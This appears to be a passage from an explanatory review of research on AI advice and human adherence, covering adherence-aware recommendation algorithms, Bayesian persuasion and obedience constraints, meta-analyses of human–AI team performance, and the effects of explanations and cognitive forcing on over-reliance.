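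The researchers tested the method on a simple version of the video game Flappy Bird, in which a bird crosses a grid, collecting stars and avoiding walls. One simulated player chased stars and another avoided walls. With β set at 0.3, the machine usually gave no advice to the star-chaser in the first stretch, which had hardly any walls, or to the wall-avoider in the second, which was mostly walls. No people took part, and the researchers set the adherence rates themselves, at 90% for most advice and 70% for the most aggressive move.

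*Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes software that learns when to show AI support and when to withhold it. It is one of the few papers to try such a policy on people, and it found that the policy helped more when people followed the advice.

Withholding some advice may also make people more likely to follow later advice. *When not to help* (2025) simulates a user who becomes less engaged as they receive more advice and then ignores it in difficult cases.

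| When the AI gave advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| **At well-chosen moments** | 91% |
| **Always** | 85% |
| **Never** | 77% |

These percentages depend on the simulation's assumptions about how fast people lose interest, so they show that timing could matter but not how much. Hospitals that sort their alerts into tiers are trying something similar by hand.

If advice changes adherence, θ is no longer a fixed number that the designer can look up. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet considered a model in which advice and adherence affect each other, but expected it to be unworkable for complex problems with many steps. They also warned that such a model would have to assume a particular reason for non-compliance, and that this assumption could be wrong.

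### Learning the adherence rate

Nobody knows θ when a system is new. *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos, 2023) estimates it as the share of past recommendations that the person followed. The software updates this estimate while it learns which actions work. The method assumes that θ stays the same and that the person's usual behaviour is already known.

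Chen and colleagues start their algorithm with the assumption that people always comply. It works out the best advice, observes the response and lowers its estimate of compliance as evidence comes in. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet instead recommend that a designer who knows only a range for θ plan for the lowest value in that range, which gives the best protection against a bad outcome.

In the two-step example, a designer who cautiously assumes that θ is 0.5 will recommend the safe choice, which people usually make anyway. Few people then reach the second step, so the software may never collect data on whether they would have followed its advice there. An optimistic algorithm can collect that data, but people who take the bold choice and then fall back on old habits get nothing. That is acceptable in a video game, but a hospital would do better to learn from simulations or low-stakes decisions,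 even though people may comply more or less often when the stakes are high.

### Advice that a rational person would follow

Everything so far treats compliance as a number to measure. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, study what makes it rational. They consider a designer who can't force anyone to do anything and can only choose what information to give. Their *obedience constraint* says that a person who receives a recommendation must not expect any other action to turn out better. The recommendation is itself evidence, so the person should first update their beliefs on hearing it. For one person, the constraint requires that for every alternative action,

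sum over all states of P(state | recommendation) × (payoff from following − payoff from the alternative) ≥ 0

Take an alarm in a building. Danger is present 10% of the time. Leaving costs 1, staying when there is danger costs 5, and staying when there is none costs nothing. The alarm always sounds when there is danger, and it also sounds in a share *f* of safe cases. Someone who hears it should leave if 5 × P(danger | alarm) is at least 1, which means

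0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9*f*) ≥ 0.2

This holds only while *f* is below about 44%.

| False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are true | Average cost of obeying every alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 69% | 0.15 |
| **20%** | 36% | 0.28 |
| **44%** | 20% | 0.50 |
| **60%** | 16% | 0.64 |

The average loss from ignoring the alarm is 0.1 × 5 = 0.50. It is therefore rational to obey an alarm that is wrong nearly 80% of the time, but not one that is wrong 84% of the time. When false alarms are that frequent, people stay put even when the danger is real, although the alarm never misses it.

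This approach lets a designer work on more than the detector. Halving the burden of leaving, perhaps with a nearer exit, would make it reasonable to obey at any false-alarm rate.

The 44% limit also depends on how likely people think danger is. Someone who thinks danger is present only 2% of the time should obey only if the false-alarm rate is below about 8%. *Robust Information Design with Heterogeneous Beliefs in Bayesian Congestion Games* (2026) deals with this problem in traffic routing, where drivers' beliefs about the roads may differ from the operator's. Bergemann and Morris show that the more someone already knows, the less a designer can influence what they do.

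### Rationality and expectations

*Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) concludes that a rational person "will definitely follow" advice that meets the constraint. Even in theory that is slightly too strong, since a person may take either of two equally good actions. The theory also predicts that everyone obeys the alarm at a false-alarm rate of 43% and nobody does at 46%, but in practice people don't change their behavior that abruptly.

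They also misjudge evidence. The radiologists who read X-rays with an AI system gave its evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved, and slightly underweighted their own estimates. If people weighed an alarm the same way, they would obey it only while the false-alarm rate was below about 12%. They would ignore an alarm with a rate of 20%, even though it would be worth obeying. We have no particular reason to expect people in a building to share the radiologists' weights, but a designer who relies on the 44% figure makes no allowance for such misjudgment.

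When a system advises several people at once, each person's best response depends on what they expect the others to do. If TCAS tells one crew to climb and the other to descend, each should obey if it expects the other to obey. If each expects the other to disobey, both should disobey, and the aircraft will still miss each other. They can collide when the crews' expectations don't match. The international rule that TCAS orders take priority therefore helps even a crew that would have obeyed anyway, because it can be more confident that the other crew will obey too.

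*What it is to Obey* (Whitmeyer, 2026) considers a designer who advises people who lack some of the relevant facts. It proves that she can be sure simple recommendations will always do as well as any other message only if she assumes that people will settle on the outcome she likes best. If she is less optimistic, in some cases she should tell people more than what to do, because the extra facts rule out the outcomes she wants to avoid.

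### From persuasion to manipulation

The obedience constraint also limits how far a designer can push people who act rationally. If the building's owner wants it empty as often as possible, the owner can raise the false-alarm rate to just under 44%. People will then leave about half the time, although there is danger only a tenth of the time, and will be hardly better off than with no alarm.

Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, give an example with a bank that is as likely to be insolvent as solvent. A depositor who stays gains at most 1, say 0.9, if the bank is solvent and loses 1 if it isn't. Withdrawing brings no gain or loss. A depositor who knew whether the bank was solvent would withdraw half the time. A regulator who wants to prevent withdrawals does best to recommend staying whenever the bank is solvent and 90%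 of the time when it is insolvent. The depositor rationally follows this advice and stays 95% of the time, but on average gains nothing from it.

The depositor in this example knows the regulator's rule because the theory assumes that the designer commits to a rule in advance and that everyone understands it. But few people know how an app or a warning system chooses its messages, so a real designer could leave them worse off than no advice would.

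A designer may also exaggerate advice to compensate for people following it only partway. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) works out the best recommendation for an adviser who expects the listener to give it only partial weight. Suppose a saver plans to put away $400 a month, the adviser thinks $600 is right, and the saver will settle halfway between the plan and whatever the adviser recommends. The adviser can get the saver to $600 by recommending $800. But a saver who notices the exaggeration will discount the advice further, and one who follows it exactly will save too much.

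Adherence-aware advice has a milder form of the same problem. In the two-step example, the software recommends the safe choice to people who comply half the time, even though the bold choice is better for anyone prepared to follow through. If it presents the safe choice as the best option, it misleads them, and a reliable follower loses 4 points. The designer could avoid this by having the software tell people that the bold choice is better if they will also follow the next step, and that the safe choice is better if they won't. People have better information than the software about whether they will follow through, though they may be too optimistic.

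### What the pooled experiments show

All this theory is about one system and its users. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI.

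When people were better than the AI, combining the two beat either alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. The person had the final say in more than 95% of the systems.

Two experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as an illustration, had nearly the same design but different tasks.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
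|---|---|---|---|
| **Spotting fake hotel reviews** | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| **Classifying birds** | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The bird result is evidence against treating compliance as random. If people had followed the AI at random and otherwise used their own judgment, their accuracy would have been between 73% and 81%. To reach 90%, they must have followed it mostly when it was right. The hotel result is consistent with random compliance, since following the AI at random 78% of the time would give 69% accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. That is discouraging, because people most need advice on tasks they are bad at.

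These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, but the pattern has lasted. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating successor to the 2024 analysis, puts the gain over people alone at 0.53 and the loss against the better of people or AI alone at 0.35. The loss is larger than in 2024, though the margins of error overlap. The loss estimate also rests on far fewer results than the gain estimate, 171 compared with 1,955, because most experiments didn't measure how the AI would have done by itself. Without that measurement, an experiment can show that AI helps people but not whether the AI would have done better alone.

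Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the 2024 result is too pessimistic. They reexamined its 74 papers and found that the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right. Only 10 of the papers included feedback. People in the typical experiment therefore had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable.

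Another way to combine people and AI is to remove the person's choice of whether to comply. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. People and AI gave separate answers and a formula merged them, so nobody could underweight the AI or count the same evidence twice. The combined diagnoses were more accurate than those of people or AI alone, because the two make different mistakes. This method works when the answer is a diagnosis on a list, but not when a person has to carry out the advice, as when a driver is told to watch the road.

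### Explanations and first answers

Explaining advice may not help people judge it. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to how well people and AI did together. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites evidence that an explanation can make people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, much as citations did for the physicians. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 people chose investments for a pension, and adding a written rationale had no detectable effect on how closely they followed the AI. Their first choice did matter, and for each extra unit of distance between it and the recommendation, 0.925 of a unit remained at the end.

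An explanation can help if it makes the answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. Anyone can check a route through a maze by tracing it, but someone given a list of the features that led a program to suspect pneumonia still has to examine the X-ray.

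Explanations may also need feedback to be useful. Among the experiments with explanations that Berger and colleagues analysed, those without feedback showed a clear loss of 0.31 compared with the better of the person or the AI alone. Those with feedback showed a gain of 0.30, although the range of uncertainty included zero. Feedback made no clear difference in experiments without explanations. None of the experiments varied feedback directly, so other differences between them could explain the pattern. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) suggests that people may also learn faster if the AI's confidence is aligned with their own.

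Many workplaces can't provide this feedback because they have the same selective-labels problem as the courts. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe work by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which even a perfectly rational doctor may never learn how well a machine recommends biopsies, and may keep overruling it indefinitely.

Cognitive forcing, such as asking people for their own answer before showing them the machine's, has a better record than explanations at reducing over-reliance. *AI Watchdog* reports that it reduces automation bias more reliably in one-off decisions. But the paper also cites an experiment in which three versions of cognitive forcing failed when 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. These versions worked least well for people who don't enjoy thinking hard, who are presumably the people designers most want to slow down. Cognitive forcing also didn't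 protect the doctors and students whose heart-sound classifier got worse.

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the advice might also increase under-reliance. People often discount advice that is far from their first judgment, according to research that *Annie, Are You Okay?* cites. Someone who has just committed to a badly wrong answer may therefore be especially reluctant to accept the right one.

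Recording a person's first answer helps the designer measure adherence as well as notice a failing system. When a machine recommends what someone was going to do anyway, the result doesn't show whether they complied. The first answer shows what the person would have done without advice, and the final answer shows whether the advice changed it. Over many cases, the two answers provide the person's usual policy and adherence rate, both of which adherence-aware software needs to choose what to recommend.
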